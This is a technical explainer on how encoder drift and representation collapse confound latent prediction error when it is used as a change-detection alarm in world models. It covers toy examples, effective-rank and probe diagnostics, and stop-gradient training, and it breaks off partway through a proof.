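# Encoder drift and representation collapse as confounds for latent-space prediction error

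## Latent prediction error as a signal of change

A world model is a neural network that forecasts what an agent will observe next from its current observation and next action. Robots use world models to plan, testing actions in the model before trying them on real objects. Forecasts can also help detect change. If a model has forecast well for weeks and then starts to forecast badly, something has probably changed. For example, a joint may have worn, someone may have swapped the wires of two motors, or the floor may have become slippery. Researchers call the gap between forecast and outcome prediction error, or surprise, a term taken from infant psychology, and some have built alarms based on it.

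Many current world models forecast a short numerical summary of the next camera image rather than the image itself. The model being tested also computes the summary used to score its forecast. A low error may therefore mean that the world still behaves as it did, or that the way the model computes the summary has changed.

### Encoder, predictor and target

The *encoder*, E, is the network that turns an observation o (a camera frame, say) into a vector of numbers. That vector, E(o), is the *latent*. The *predictor*, f, takes the current latent and the action a and forecasts the next latent. One step later the agent makes a new observation o', the encoder turns that into a latent too, and this latent, E(o'), is the *target*, the thing the forecast should have matched. *Latent prediction error* is the squared distance between the two:

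error = ‖f(E(o), a) − E(o')‖²

In practice this means subtracting the two vectors number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a small model with latents of 192 numbers on this distance, plus a second term that keeps the latents varied. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) gives a more general form, which allows any measure of distance and a separate encoder for the target. In the basic case, one encoder handles both the current observation and the target, but some models take their targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

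Two families of model work this way. In *self-predictive reinforcement learning*, an agent that learns its behaviour from rewards also trains an encoder and a predictor to forecast its own future latents. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), researchers adopted this approach because it lets the agent learn from less experience. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), proposed by Yann LeCun in 2022, makes latent prediction the main training task, usually on images or video and without any reward. JEPAs can now control machines. The model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from internet video, then from 62 hours of robot recordings, and could plan how to grasp and move objects in places it had not seen.

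### Why designers predict latents and not pixels

Much of an image is irrelevant, unpredictable or both, so a model that predicts the next image pixel by pixel, instead of its latent representation, uses capacity on details such as the individual leaves of a tree. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for leaving pixel reconstruction out of its world model.

Unpredictable detail also makes it harder for an alarm to detect a change. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, built an artificial world in which the size of this problem is easy to calculate. Each observation is a list of 102 numbers. Two of them give a position, which every action moves by exactly 0.3. The other 100 are noise, drawn afresh at each step with variance 1. Suppose a model forecasts this world as accurately as possible, and someone then reverses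 the effect of every action. The position now lands 0.6 away from the forecast, which adds 0.36 to the squared error. If the model forecasts the raw observation, that 0.36 is added to a noise term with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. The error would have to be averaged over some 1,500 steps to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the shift. If the model forecasts a latent that holds only the position, the error goes from 0 to 0.36 in a single step.

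Trained encoders can come close to the second case. Scardecchia and Yang trained one so that its latent could be used to pick out the true next observation among decoys. Its next-latent error was two orders of magnitude below that of an encoder trained to reconstruct the observation. The latent had lost nearly all other information about the observation, but that hardly matters in this world because the rest is noise.

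In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved for linear models that matching latents is safer when the input's irrelevant features are large, and that reconstruction is preferable when they are small. Their models match two altered copies of one input rather than two successive moments, so the result applies to forecasting only by analogy.

Video gives more direct evidence. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of clips to V-JEPA, an earlier video JEPA. One clip in each pair contained a physical impossibility, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured the latent prediction error through each clip and compared the two. On the IntPhys benchmark, the impossible clip produced more error in 98% of pairs, compared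 with 50% expected from guessing. A comparable model that predicts pixels did barely better than untrained networks. The two models had different training data, so the choice of target does not explain the whole gap, and V-JEPA's own score fell to 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. Still, the gap on IntPhys is large and explains much of the appeal of latent error as a measure of surprise.

### From an error to an alarm

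To use latent prediction error as an alarm, an operator needs to know how large the error is when nothing is wrong (the *baseline*) and the level at which to act (the *threshold*). Operators usually run the system under normal conditions, collect the errors, and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of normal runs would exceed it.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested latent prediction error as a failure score for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They trained the world model only on normal runs. For each further run, they smoothed the score over a window of 50 samples and kept the highest smoothed value. They set the alarm threshold at the 85th percentile of those values across normal runs that the model had not trained on, so about 15% of normal runs should set off the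 alarm. The alarm correctly classified about 88% of normal runs and 88% of failures, which were mostly dropped cables. These results are encouraging, but the test included only seven normal runs and nine failures, and the results varied a good deal depending on which runs set the threshold. Ward and colleagues also warn that the expected false-alarm rate holds only while deployment resembles calibration, and worn hardware or a shifting sensor is enough to invalidate it.

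The smoothing helps because a single large error can come from a lasting change or a passing glitch, and it is generally hard to tell which from one observation, as *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out. Waiting for several large errors before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The monitor in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) averages over several steps to compute its score. It also divides each error by the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so an error counts for less when the model was less certain of its forecast.

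When the method works, changes are easy to see in the prediction error. In three simulated environments, Maes and colleagues found that their model's error stayed low along ordinary trajectories and spiked when an object teleported to a random place.

### Where the target comes from

An alarm based on prediction error is built the same way for pixels and for latents, but the source of the target differs. The camera supplies the next image, so its pixel values don't depend on what the model has learned or forgotten. The next latent comes from the encoder, which is part of the model being tested, so a change in the model can change the target as well as the prediction.

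Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) train an agent on both kinds of target at once in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*. One term of the training loss measures the distance between a predicted latent and a latent computed by a copy of the agent's own encoder. Another measures the distance between a decoded prediction and the actual next observation. They add the second term because latent prediction alone does not force changes in the latent to correspond to changes in what the agent sees.

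*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares latent prediction with value learning, in which an agent learns to forecast its total future reward. Value learning also uses the agent's own later forecasts as targets, but each target includes a real reward from the environment, which ties it to something outside the agent. Latent prediction error has no obvious equivalent of that reward.

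In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) point out that the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. During training, the predictor adjusts to whatever the encoder produces. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if a model has zero error, applying any invertible linear map to its latents, such as a rotation or a stretch, and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the error at zero. Nothing in the world determines which of these versions is correct.

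The simplest case is a change of scale. Doubling every latent and every forecast quadruples any nonzero squared error, even though the world is the same and the model has learned nothing. Scardecchia and Yang therefore divide the error by the variance of the latents, so that a model that always guesses the average scores 1. Without some such correction, a threshold set for one encoder is of little use for another, or for the same encoder after more training.

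Latent prediction error depends on the world, the predictor and the encoder. If the rule that links actions to outcomes changes, the target moves away from the forecast. If the predictor changes, the forecast moves. If the encoder changes, the forecast and the target both move, possibly together.

A *confound* is anything other than the quantity of interest that also affects the measurement, so the measurement alone is not enough to tell their effects apart. When latent prediction error is used to detect change in the world, the predictor and the encoder are both confounds because they also affect the error.

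Hristov and colleagues note that a high error may come from appearance, static content, motion or ordinary model error, as well as from real physical inconsistency. The evidence on colour is mixed. Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour mid-trajectory and found no significant rise in their model's error. Hristov and colleagues tested released versions of the same model and found that colour changes did raise the error. At the stronger settings, colour changes raised it more than a wrong action that altered the image to a similar degree. The second experiment made the more demanding comparison, and given its results, it would be unwise to treat a high error from this model as a sign of changed physics without first ruling out changed colours.

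Confounds can also lower the error, which is worse for a monitor because no one investigates when no alarm is raised. An encoder can lower the error by discarding information (collapse), or by changing during training (drift) so that its new latents fit the old forecasts (absorption). *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a case in which two actions have different physical outcomes, but the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent, and the predictor can reach an error of exactly zero.

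### An agent on a line

A very small example, invented for illustration, contains all of these parts. An agent lives on a line. Its position x is a single number, which it observes directly, and at each step it takes an action a that is either +1 or −1. The rule of the world is

x' = x + a

so that an action of +1 moves the agent one unit to the right. The encoder multiplies the position by a number w, which makes the latent z = w x. The predictor adds a multiple of the action to the latent, so the predicted next latent is z + c a. Training can adjust the two numbers w and c.

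The forecast is w x + c a. The target is what the encoder gives for the new position, w(x + a), or w x + w a. Subtract one from the other and the terms in x cancel, which leaves (w − c) a. Since a is always +1 or −1, its square is 1, and therefore

error = (w − c)²

The position cancels out, so the error is the same everywhere on the line. The error is zero when w = c = 1, because the latent then equals the position and the predictor adds one unit for an action of +1, which is how far the position actually moves.

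Now someone reverses the controls. The rule becomes

x' = x − a

and an action of +1 moves the agent to the left. Nobody retrains the model, so the forecast is still w x + c a, but the target is now w(x − a), or w x − w a. The gap between them has size w + c whichever action the agent takes, and

error = (w + c)²

For the untouched model, with w = c = 1, the squared error is 4. If an agent at position 5 takes the action +1, the model predicts position 6 but the agent arrives at 4, a miss of 2. The baseline error was zero and this world has no noise, so an alarm with a threshold of, say, 1 goes off on the first step.

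Hristov and colleagues ran much the same test on real models. They kept the observed outcome fixed and gave the predictor the opposite of the action that had produced it. In the example on the line, this also yields (w + c)². Over 256 episodes per task, the error rose in all three models. The average rise for LeWorldModel was 1.88 on one task and 0.38 on another, while for DINO-WM and JEPA-WM it was below 0.004. Each model's error is a distance in its own latent space, so the smaller rises do not mean that DINO-WM and JEPA-WM are less sensitive to a reversal.

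## Representation collapse and how to detect it

In the example on the line, the alarm went off because the latent held the agent's position and the reversal changed how that position moved. Training only on latent prediction error does not specifically reward an encoder for keeping the position. The encoder can also lower the error by making its own targets easier to predict, and the easiest target is one that never changes. Researchers call the resulting loss of variation *representation collapse*.

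### Complete and dimensional collapse

In *complete collapse*, the encoder gives every observation o the same latent, so E(o) = k for some fixed vector k. In *dimensional collapse*, the latents still vary, but only along a few directions. If latents are three-dimensional, for example, complete collapse puts every observation at one point, and dimensional collapse puts them all on a plane or a line.

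*On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) distinguishes complete collapse, in which the variance of the latents vanishes, from dimensional collapse, in which the variance remains but the components of the latent become strongly correlated. Some components then repeat information already in others.

Preventing complete collapse does not prevent dimensional collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) tests SimCLR, an image encoder whose training loss rules out a constant latent by pushing the latents of different images apart. SimCLR's latents for the validation images had 128 dimensions, but their variance had still fallen to zero along some directions. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) treats complete collapse as the extreme case of dimensional collapse, in which the latents do not vary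 in any direction.

A latent can be hard to interpret without having collapsed. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, distinguish losing information from mixing it, where each number in the latent combines several facts about the world. For example, a latent that holds x + y and x − y is mixed but has lost no information about x and y, because simple arithmetic recovers both.

### Why a constant encoder has zero error

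Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, proves that a completely collapsed model can have a perfect score. The argument needs two assumptions. The encoder is constant, so E(o) = k for every observation. The predictor leaves that constant fixed, so f(k, a) = k for every action. Now take any step, from observation o through action a to observation o':

forecast = f(E(o), a) = f(k, a) = k

target = E(o') = k

error = ‖k − k‖² = 0

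A squared distance cannot be negative, so no other model can have a lower error. The error is zero regardless of the rule that links o to o', so it would stay zero if that rule changed.

The predictor in this solution can be the identity function, which maps any vector to itself, so k doesn't have to be zero. Huang trained models with a loss that also rewards simple predictors, which further encourages collapse, and one of the pendulum experiments reached the collapsed solution when nothing in the loss opposed it. The proof shows only that the solution exists, so how often training reaches it has to be measured experimentally.

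It also matters that the target is constant. If the encoder gives every current observation the same latent but the targets still vary, the forecast depends only on the action. The best forecast is then the average target for each action, and the variance around that average remains as error. *VJEPA* (2026) proves that a constant latent for the current observation is not optimal as long as different observations have different targets and the model is flexible enough to exploit the difference. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) makes the same point about images but warns that a text encoder can get around it by giving several plausible continuations nearly the same latent, which reduces the variance of the targets and therefore the error.

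Varied targets protect against collapse, but in most latent world models the same encoder, or a copy of it, produces the targets. Because the prediction error itself does not prevent collapse, designers add penalties on low variance or limit which parts of the model each update can change.

### Collapse and useful compression

Discarding information is also the main reason for predicting latents. In Scardecchia and Yang's artificial world, all but two of the numbers in each observation were noise, so the ideal latent varies along only two directions, however many dimensions it has. Anyone who counted those directions without knowing about the noise would wrongly diagnose severe dimensional collapse.

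According to Huang, an encoder may discard incidental detail, but it has compressed too far once the latent lacks information needed to predict how the state will develop. By that standard, a latent that varies along only a few directions can be a good sign, and *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* describes conditions under which dimensional collapse helps.

An alarm may need information that the task does not. A robot that drives on level floors does not need to track its own tilt, so an encoder that drops tilt has compressed sensibly for driving. But if a tyre then loses air and the robot starts to lean, an alarm based on that latent cannot detect the lean. Whether discarding information counts as compression or collapse therefore depends on which changes the operator wants to detect, and the encoder's training loss usually does not reflect that.

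### What each kind does to an alarm

On the line, the error is (w − c)² before the reversal and (w + c)² after it, so with w = c = 1 it jumps from 0 to 4. Now let the encoder shrink its latents until w = c = 0.1. The model still forecasts perfectly under the old rule, but after the reversal the error is only

(0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04

An alarm with a threshold of 1 does not go off, although the agent is moving in the wrong direction as before. When w = c = 0, which is complete collapse, the error stays at 0 after the reversal.

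A partly shrunken latent need not defeat the alarm if the threshold shrinks with it. Suppose the floor is slightly uneven, so that each step misses its mark by a random amount with variance 0.01. The encoder multiplies this noise by w along with everything else, and the average errors become:

| | Error before the reversal | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = c = 1 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 401 |
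| w = c = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0401 | 401 |

An alarm set to go off at, say, 100 times the background error works equally well in both rows, but only if the background shrinks with the latent. If the 0.01 instead comes from somewhere after the encoder, such as rounding or a predictor that never fits quite right, it stays at 0.01 whatever w is. The ratio of error to background is then 401 for w = 1, 5 for w = 0.1, and 1.04 for w = 0.01, and an operator could hardly distinguish the last of these from normal operation.

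Differences of scale cause problems in real monitors too. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns from demonstrations and also predicts a latent 0.2 seconds ahead. In 5,200 simulated runs on eight tasks, failed runs tended to have higher early prediction errors than successful runs on the same task. A randomly chosen failed run had a higher error than a randomly chosen successful one 75% of the time on the best task and 55% on the worst. Pooling the raw errors from all the tasks reduced the figure to 50%, which is chance level, because the scale of the error differed between tasks. This happened even though the error was already divided by the overall size of the target latent.

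Dimensional collapse is harder to repair. Let the agent move on a plane, with position (x, y), and let it take two actions at each step, each +1 or −1:

x' = x + a and y' = y + b

The latent has room for two numbers, but the encoder fills only the first, so the latent is (x, 0). The predictor forecasts (x + a, 0), which is always right. If the second control is reversed, so that y' = y − b, the forecast and the target are both still (x + a, 0), and the error is exactly zero. Lowering the threshold or dividing by the background does not help detect the reversal, because y appears in neither the forecast nor the target.

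The same model responds normally to a change in the first control, a, and reversing it produces the full jump of 4. An operator who tested the alarm by reversing a would reasonably but wrongly conclude that it worked.

### Standard deviation, effective rank and probes

Since the error does not reveal what an encoder has dropped, researchers look at the latents directly. The simplest measurement is the *standard deviation* of each number in the latent over a set of N observations. If zᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the latent of observation i, and mⱼ is the average of that number, then

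sⱼ = √( Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ − mⱼ)² / N )

In complete collapse every sⱼ is zero. The result depends on which observations are used. An encoder might give two rooms different latents but keep the latent constant while the robot moves around within one room. The latents would then have adequate spread across rooms but none within a run, and an alarm based on one-step forecasts depends on the spread within a run.

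Standard deviations, taken one at a time, do not reveal that two numbers in the latent are copies of each other. The *effective rank* does. It starts from the covariance matrix of the latents, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* computes effective rank from the variances. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the singular values of the matrix of latents instead. For centred latents, this is equivalent to using standard deviations, which gives weak directions more weight. Both versions can detect latents that technically vary in every direction but hardly vary in most of them. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023),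 some researchers use such measures of rank to estimate, without labels, how useful an encoder will be for later tasks.

A *linear probe* tests for one particular piece of information. The researcher freezes the encoder, records the true value y of some quantity for a set of observations, and fits a linear formula that computes an estimate ŷ from the latent. The score comes from observations held out of the fit:

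R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. A score of 1 means that the latent gives the quantity exactly, and 0 means that the estimate is no better than guessing the average. Holding out data is essential, because a latent with thousands of numbers can fit almost anything on the data used for the fit.

The agent on the plane shows how the three measurements differ. Suppose x and y are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A third quantity, the wall's brightness u, also has variance 1, is independent of position, and stays constant throughout a run. Each encoder below has a predictor that is perfect under the old rule, so the error before the change is zero.

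| Latent | Standard deviations | Effective rank | Probe R² for y | Error after reversing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (0.1x, 0.1y) | 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (x, 0.1y) | 1, 0.1 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (x + y, x + y) | 1.41, 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| (x, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (x, u) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the variances are 1 and 0.01, so their shares pᵢ of the total are 0.990 and 0.0099. The entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is 0.0555, which gives an effective rank of exp(0.0555) = 1.06. Using standard deviations instead of variances gives the same latents an effective rank of 1.36, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same formula. The probe recovers y perfectly in this row because it can multiply by 10, but the alarm's error is a hundred times smaller than in the first row. A probe can therefore recover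 information that contributes almost nothing to the error.

In the fourth row, both standard deviations are higher than in the healthy case, and reversing b produces a larger error. Only the effective rank and the half-successful probe reveal the problem. The latent holds the sum of the coordinates but not their difference. If someone swaps the wires of the two motors, so that a moves y and b moves x, the sum still changes by a + b and the error stays at zero. After the same swap, the healthy encoder in the first row has an error of 8 whenever a and b differ.

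The sixth row passes both statistical checks. The encoder has replaced y with the brightness of the wall, which is easy to predict because it does not change. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that latent prediction encourages this kind of replacement, since encoding a visual feature that persists between frames lowers the error directly, while the effect of an action may take a complicated calculation to predict. The usual penalties against collapse do not prevent this because they act on the overall spread of the latents, and varied scenery provides plenty of it.

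Their own test checks whether a model predicts different outcomes for actions that have different physical results. From a given state, the model predicts how the latent would change under each of several candidate actions, and the distances between these predictions are compared with the differences between the physical results. For LeWorldModel, which trains with such a penalty, the rank correlation was 0.35 on a navigation task. It rose to 0.53 when they also trained the model so that the action could be identified from the change in the latent. The test requires the true physical outcomes, but it is a closer measure than rank of what an alarm for changed controls depends on.

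### Collapse in trained models

In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) report a case much like the sixth row. They trained several kinds of encoder on a simulated spring system whose observations did not show velocity directly, then probed each latent for it. They counted a run as a failure if held-out R² was below 0.05 or effective rank was below 2. One type of recurrent network failed mainly because of low rank. A plain feed-forward network had an acceptable rank but a probe score near zero. In a separate comparison over five training runs, the feed-forward network's average score was 0.018, while the two best models scored about 0.9.

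Radha and Goktas consider a near-zero probe score direct evidence of collapse, which seems slightly too strong. Each score measures only one quantity, so a latent without velocity may still hold position. A linear probe can also miss information that the latent stores nonlinearly. But a score of 0.018 is disqualifying for an alarm meant to detect changes in velocity, whatever the cause.

The training loss is a poor guide to whether an encoder has collapsed. Many models add a penalty to the loss to keep their latents varied. Near the end of training, this penalty settles close to a limit built into its formula, so the total loss levels off above zero whether or not the encoder has collapsed, and the training curves of a collapsed encoder and a healthy one can look nearly identical.

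Collapse can also be quick. *Clin-JEPA* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast the condition of intensive-care patients hour by hour, with a language model as the encoder. The standard deviation of the latent across the hours of a single patient's record began at 0.700, and the paper counted anything below 0.05 as collapse. In the full method, the predictor first trains alone on a frozen encoder, and the standard deviation never fell below 0.22. In two comparison runs without this warm-up, it fell below 0.05 within 800 to 2,250 training steps.

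By the other measurements, the two runs had gone wrong in different ways:

| Encoder | Spread on held-out data | Effective rank | Variance in the top 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.627 | 1,466 | 77% |
| Comparison run in the style of V-JEPA 2 | 0.049 | 1,111 | 79% |
| Clin-JEPA without warm-up | 0.032 | 662 | 91% |

In the V-JEPA 2-style run, the latents had become about 16 times smaller overall, which is enough to account for the whole fall in spread. Their variance was distributed over the available directions much as before, so Yang and colleagues count only the run without warm-up as truly collapsed. The V-JEPA 2-style run resembles the agent on the line with w reduced from 1 to less than 0.1. A fixed threshold would fail there, but one that scales with the background might still work. The run without warm-up had also lost directions, which no choice of threshold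 can restore.

Whether collapse is detected can also depend on where one measures. In many models the encoder's output passes through a *projector*, a small extra network, before the loss compares forecast and target. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on four control tasks together, with a penalty that kept the projector's output varied. They measured the share of the output's *energy*, the average of its squared numbers, that came from differences between observations rather than from a component common to all of them. A run counted as collapsed if that share was below 5% in the encoder's output at the end of training. Of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed and five were degraded. With a different implementation of the network's attention layers, none of the ten collapsed, but all were degraded. After one pass through the data, the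 median share was 3.3% in the encoder's output and 35.5% in the projector's.

The projector's output looked less collapsed because the projector contained a *batch normalisation* step, which subtracts each number's average over a batch of observations and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the encoder outputs 9.9 for one observation and 10.1 for another. The common component is 10, and the differences from it account for about 0.01% of the energy, roughly the share that Sun and colleagues found before training. Normalisation turns the two values into −1 and +1, so a penalty applied after this step has nothing to correct. Because the subtraction removes any common component, no loss computed afterwards can push the encoder to reduce it.

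*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* describes the opposite pattern in image models, where collapse appears after the projector but not before it. It is safest to measure in both places, because the projector's output affects the alarm's error and the projector cannot recover information the encoder has already lost.

### Why neither a low nor a high error settles the matter

The results of Sun and colleagues show that a suspiciously low prediction error is not a reliable sign of collapse, although the zero-error proof might suggest that it is. To remedy collapse, they added a term to the loss that acts directly on the encoder's output, and all ten runs produced healthy latents. The table shows LeWorldModel before training and after one pass through the data.

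| Model | Share of energy from differences | Effective rank | Prediction error | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01% | 33.2 | 0.078 | 21.5% |
| No penalty (10 of 10 collapsed) | 0.00% | 69.4 | 6.377 | 24.1% |
| Penalty on projector only (5 of 10 collapsed) | 3.3% | 14.5 | 0.995 | 31.9% |
| Additional term on encoder | 98.6% | 52.7 | 0.017 | 65.0% |

Prediction error did not rank these models correctly by health. The healthiest models had the lowest error and the fully collapsed ones had the highest, but the untrained model, whose latents were nearly constant, also had a low error, well below that of the partly trained model in the third row.

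The effective rank of 69.4 in the second row is an artefact of numerical rounding. The latents there hardly varied, and effective rank depends only on how the variance is divided up, not on how much there is. The standard deviation has to be checked first, because effective rank is meaningful only when the latents vary by more than rounding error.

A collapsed model can have a high error even though the proof gives it zero. One possible reason is that the proof requires the predictor to leave the constant latent fixed, which a predictor may not do. On the line, let w = 0 and c = 1. Every latent is 0, but the predictor still adds the action and forecasts +1 or −1. The error is (0 − 1)² = 1 before the controls are reversed and (0 + 1)² = 1 afterward. An operator who calibrated an alarm on this model would take an error of 1 as normal, and reversing the controls would never change that error.

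Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. When Yang and colleagues ran their forecasts 48 hours ahead, Clin-JEPA's error grew to 2.21 times its one-hour value, while the error of a predictor trained on the original encoder grew to only 1.39 times. This smaller growth does not show that the original encoder is more stable. That encoder placed a patient's state at 48 hours hardly any farther from the starting state than the state at one hour, so the error had little room to grow. Yang and colleagues therefore divided each error by that of a forecast of no change. By this measure, Clin-JEPA's forecasts were 6% worse at 48 hours than at one hour, and the other model's were 36% worse. The same division would help correct an alarm for a change of scale, but it would not help if the latent had lost the quantity of interest.

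A fall in error during training is also ambiguous. In the *JEPA Policy* experiments, the latent prediction loss fell by 97.7% in the first 1,000 steps of four training runs. Over the same steps, the latents in every run became so concentrated that 32 directions held at least 95% of their variance, and they recovered only partly afterwards. Some of the drop in loss may have come from real learning, but the timing suggests that simpler targets also lowered it.

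In one run from the same work, on a single task, the controller learned from latent prediction alone, with no training signal from the demonstrated actions. The effective rank of its latents was 24 out of a possible 384, compared with 181 in the normal run. The average cosine similarity between the latents of two different observations rose from 0.02 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Yet the predictor did better on a common forecasting test, picking the true next latent out of 256 candidates 98% of the time, compared with 53% in the normal run. The few remaining directions were easier to predict, and an operator with only the forecasting scores would have preferred the collapsed model.

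## Stop-gradients and other ways to prevent collapse

Many latent world models train without collapsing, even though collapse could give them zero error. Some add a loss term that penalises collapse. Others keep the plain prediction loss and change only how training computes each update, usually with a *stop-gradient*.

### The stop-gradient step by step

Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how slightly raising each of the network's adjustable numbers would change the error, and then shifts each number a little in the direction that lowers the error. In latent prediction, the encoder affects the error in two ways, because it produces both the predictor's input and the target. An ordinary gradient includes both effects, so a step can lower the error by moving the target toward the forecast, which doesn't improve the model's account of the world, as well as by moving the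 forecast toward the target.

A stop-gradient leaves out the effect through the target. One training step then runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes the current latent, and the predictor forecasts the next one.
2. The encoder computes the target from the next observation, and the program stores it as plain numbers.
3. The program computes the gradient as though the stored numbers did not depend on the encoder.
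4. The encoder and the predictor change accordingly.
5. At the next step, the updated encoder computes a new target.

The last item is easy to overlook. A stop-gradient doesn't freeze the encoder, and the targets go on changing whenever the encoder does.

Suppose training on the line starts at w = 1 and c = 0. The latent then equals the position, but the predictor ignores the action, so the error (w − c)² is 1. The table shows the gradient for w when the agent takes the action +1 from two different positions. A positive gradient means training lowers w.

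| Position | Forecast | Target | Gradient for w, both branches | Gradient for w, stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | +2 | −6 |
| −3 | −3 | −2 | +2 | +6 |

With gradients through both branches, w falls at every position. At equal learning rates, the predictor's number c rises at the same rate, so w + c stays at 1 and training ends at w = c = 0.5. With a worse start, w = 1 and c = −1, the sum stays at 0 and training ends in complete collapse at w = c = 0.

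With a stop-gradient, the gradients for w at positions 3 and −3 cancel. In general, the average gradient for w is 2(c − w) times the average of a·x, which is zero if the actions are independent of the position and the positions are centred on zero. So w stays at 1, and c rises until it also equals 1. Both trained models have an error of zero, but reversing the controls raises it to 1 in the model trained through both branches and to 4 in the one trained with a stop-gradient.

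Without the independence condition, the scale of the latent, and with it the size of any alarm, depends on how the agent happened to behave during training. If the agent tends to steer back toward the centre, so that a·x averages −0.5, stop-gradient training ends at w = c = 0.67. If it tends to move outward and the average is +0.5, training ends at w = c = 2. A faster predictor reduces this effect because c reaches w before w has moved far. If c learns ten times as fast as w, training with the inward-steering agent ends at 0.95 instead of 0.67.

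In the stop-gradient version, c moves toward w but w does not respond to c. This could not happen if both were descending the same error surface. More generally, Maes and colleagues note that training with stop-gradients or slowly updated targets does not usually minimise any well-defined quantity, which is one reason theory about these methods has lagged behind their use.

### BYOL and SimSiam

The technique became prominent through image encoders. *Bootstrap your own latent* (BYOL, 2020) trains a network to predict the latent of one altered copy of an image from another altered copy. The targets come from a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Earlier methods had also pushed the latents of different images apart, but BYOL worked without doing so.

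BYOL's experiment did not show whether the slow copy or the stop-gradient prevented collapse. Accuracy without the slow copy was 0.3%, but no gradient flows into the copy, so BYOL had always used both. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested the stop-gradient separately. Their model, SimSiam, uses one encoder for both copies of the image, with a small predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. After training, they froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its output. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 67.7%. When they removed only the stop-gradient, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

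Chance accuracy alone does not prove collapse, because a model whose training diverges would also score 0.1%. Chen and He therefore scaled each latent to length 1 and measured the standard deviation of each of its 2,048 numbers across images. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and every standard deviation went to zero. With the stop-gradient, the standard deviations stayed near 1/√2048, or about 0.022, the value expected if the latents pointed in all directions equally.

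The stop-gradient was not enough by itself. Without the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. With the standard loss, this happens because the loss predicts each copy of the image from the other and adds the two results. With no predictor, the gradient that the stop-gradient removes from one half of the sum reappears in the other, so training moves in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient. A predictor frozen at random values also failed, with 1.5% accuracy, but the loss stayed high and the latents did not collapse.

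A fast-learning predictor can also let BYOL work without its slow copy. In an appendix, *Bootstrap your own latent* reports runs that used the current encoder as the target and gave the predictor its own learning rate. The latents typically collapsed or performed poorly when the predictor learned no faster than the layers just before it, but did not collapse when it learned fast enough. Chen and He cite a later BYOL result of 66.9% accuracy with the predictor's learning rate raised tenfold. The appendix suggests that a slow target helps partly by keeping the predictor close to optimal.

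These experiments show that an encoder trained with a stop-gradient can preserve enough information to classify photographs. They don't involve successive moments or actions, and high accuracy on ImageNet is no evidence that a latent contains the information required for an alarm.

### The theorem of Tang and colleagues

Tang and colleagues explained why a stop-gradient and a good predictor work together, using a model simple enough for an exact proof. The world has a finite number of states and the agent's behaviour is fixed, so the transition probabilities between states are fixed. The encoder is a table Φ whose row x is the k-dimensional latent of state x. The predictor is a k × k matrix P that multiplies the current latent to give the forecast. The loss L is the average squared distance between forecast and target.

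The theorem assumes that P is always the best possible predictor for the current table. It also assumes that the table follows a *semi-gradient* (the gradient computed with a stop-gradient on the target) in steps so small that training becomes continuous. Under these conditions, the matrix ΦᵀΦ never changes.

Each entry of ΦᵀΦ is the inner product of two columns of the table. The diagonal entries are the columns' squared lengths, and the off-diagonal entries then determine the angles between columns. If these lengths and angles cannot change, the columns cannot shrink to zero, and columns that initially point in different directions cannot align.

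To prove this, let A = ΦP be the table of forecasts, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A, with the targets held constant.

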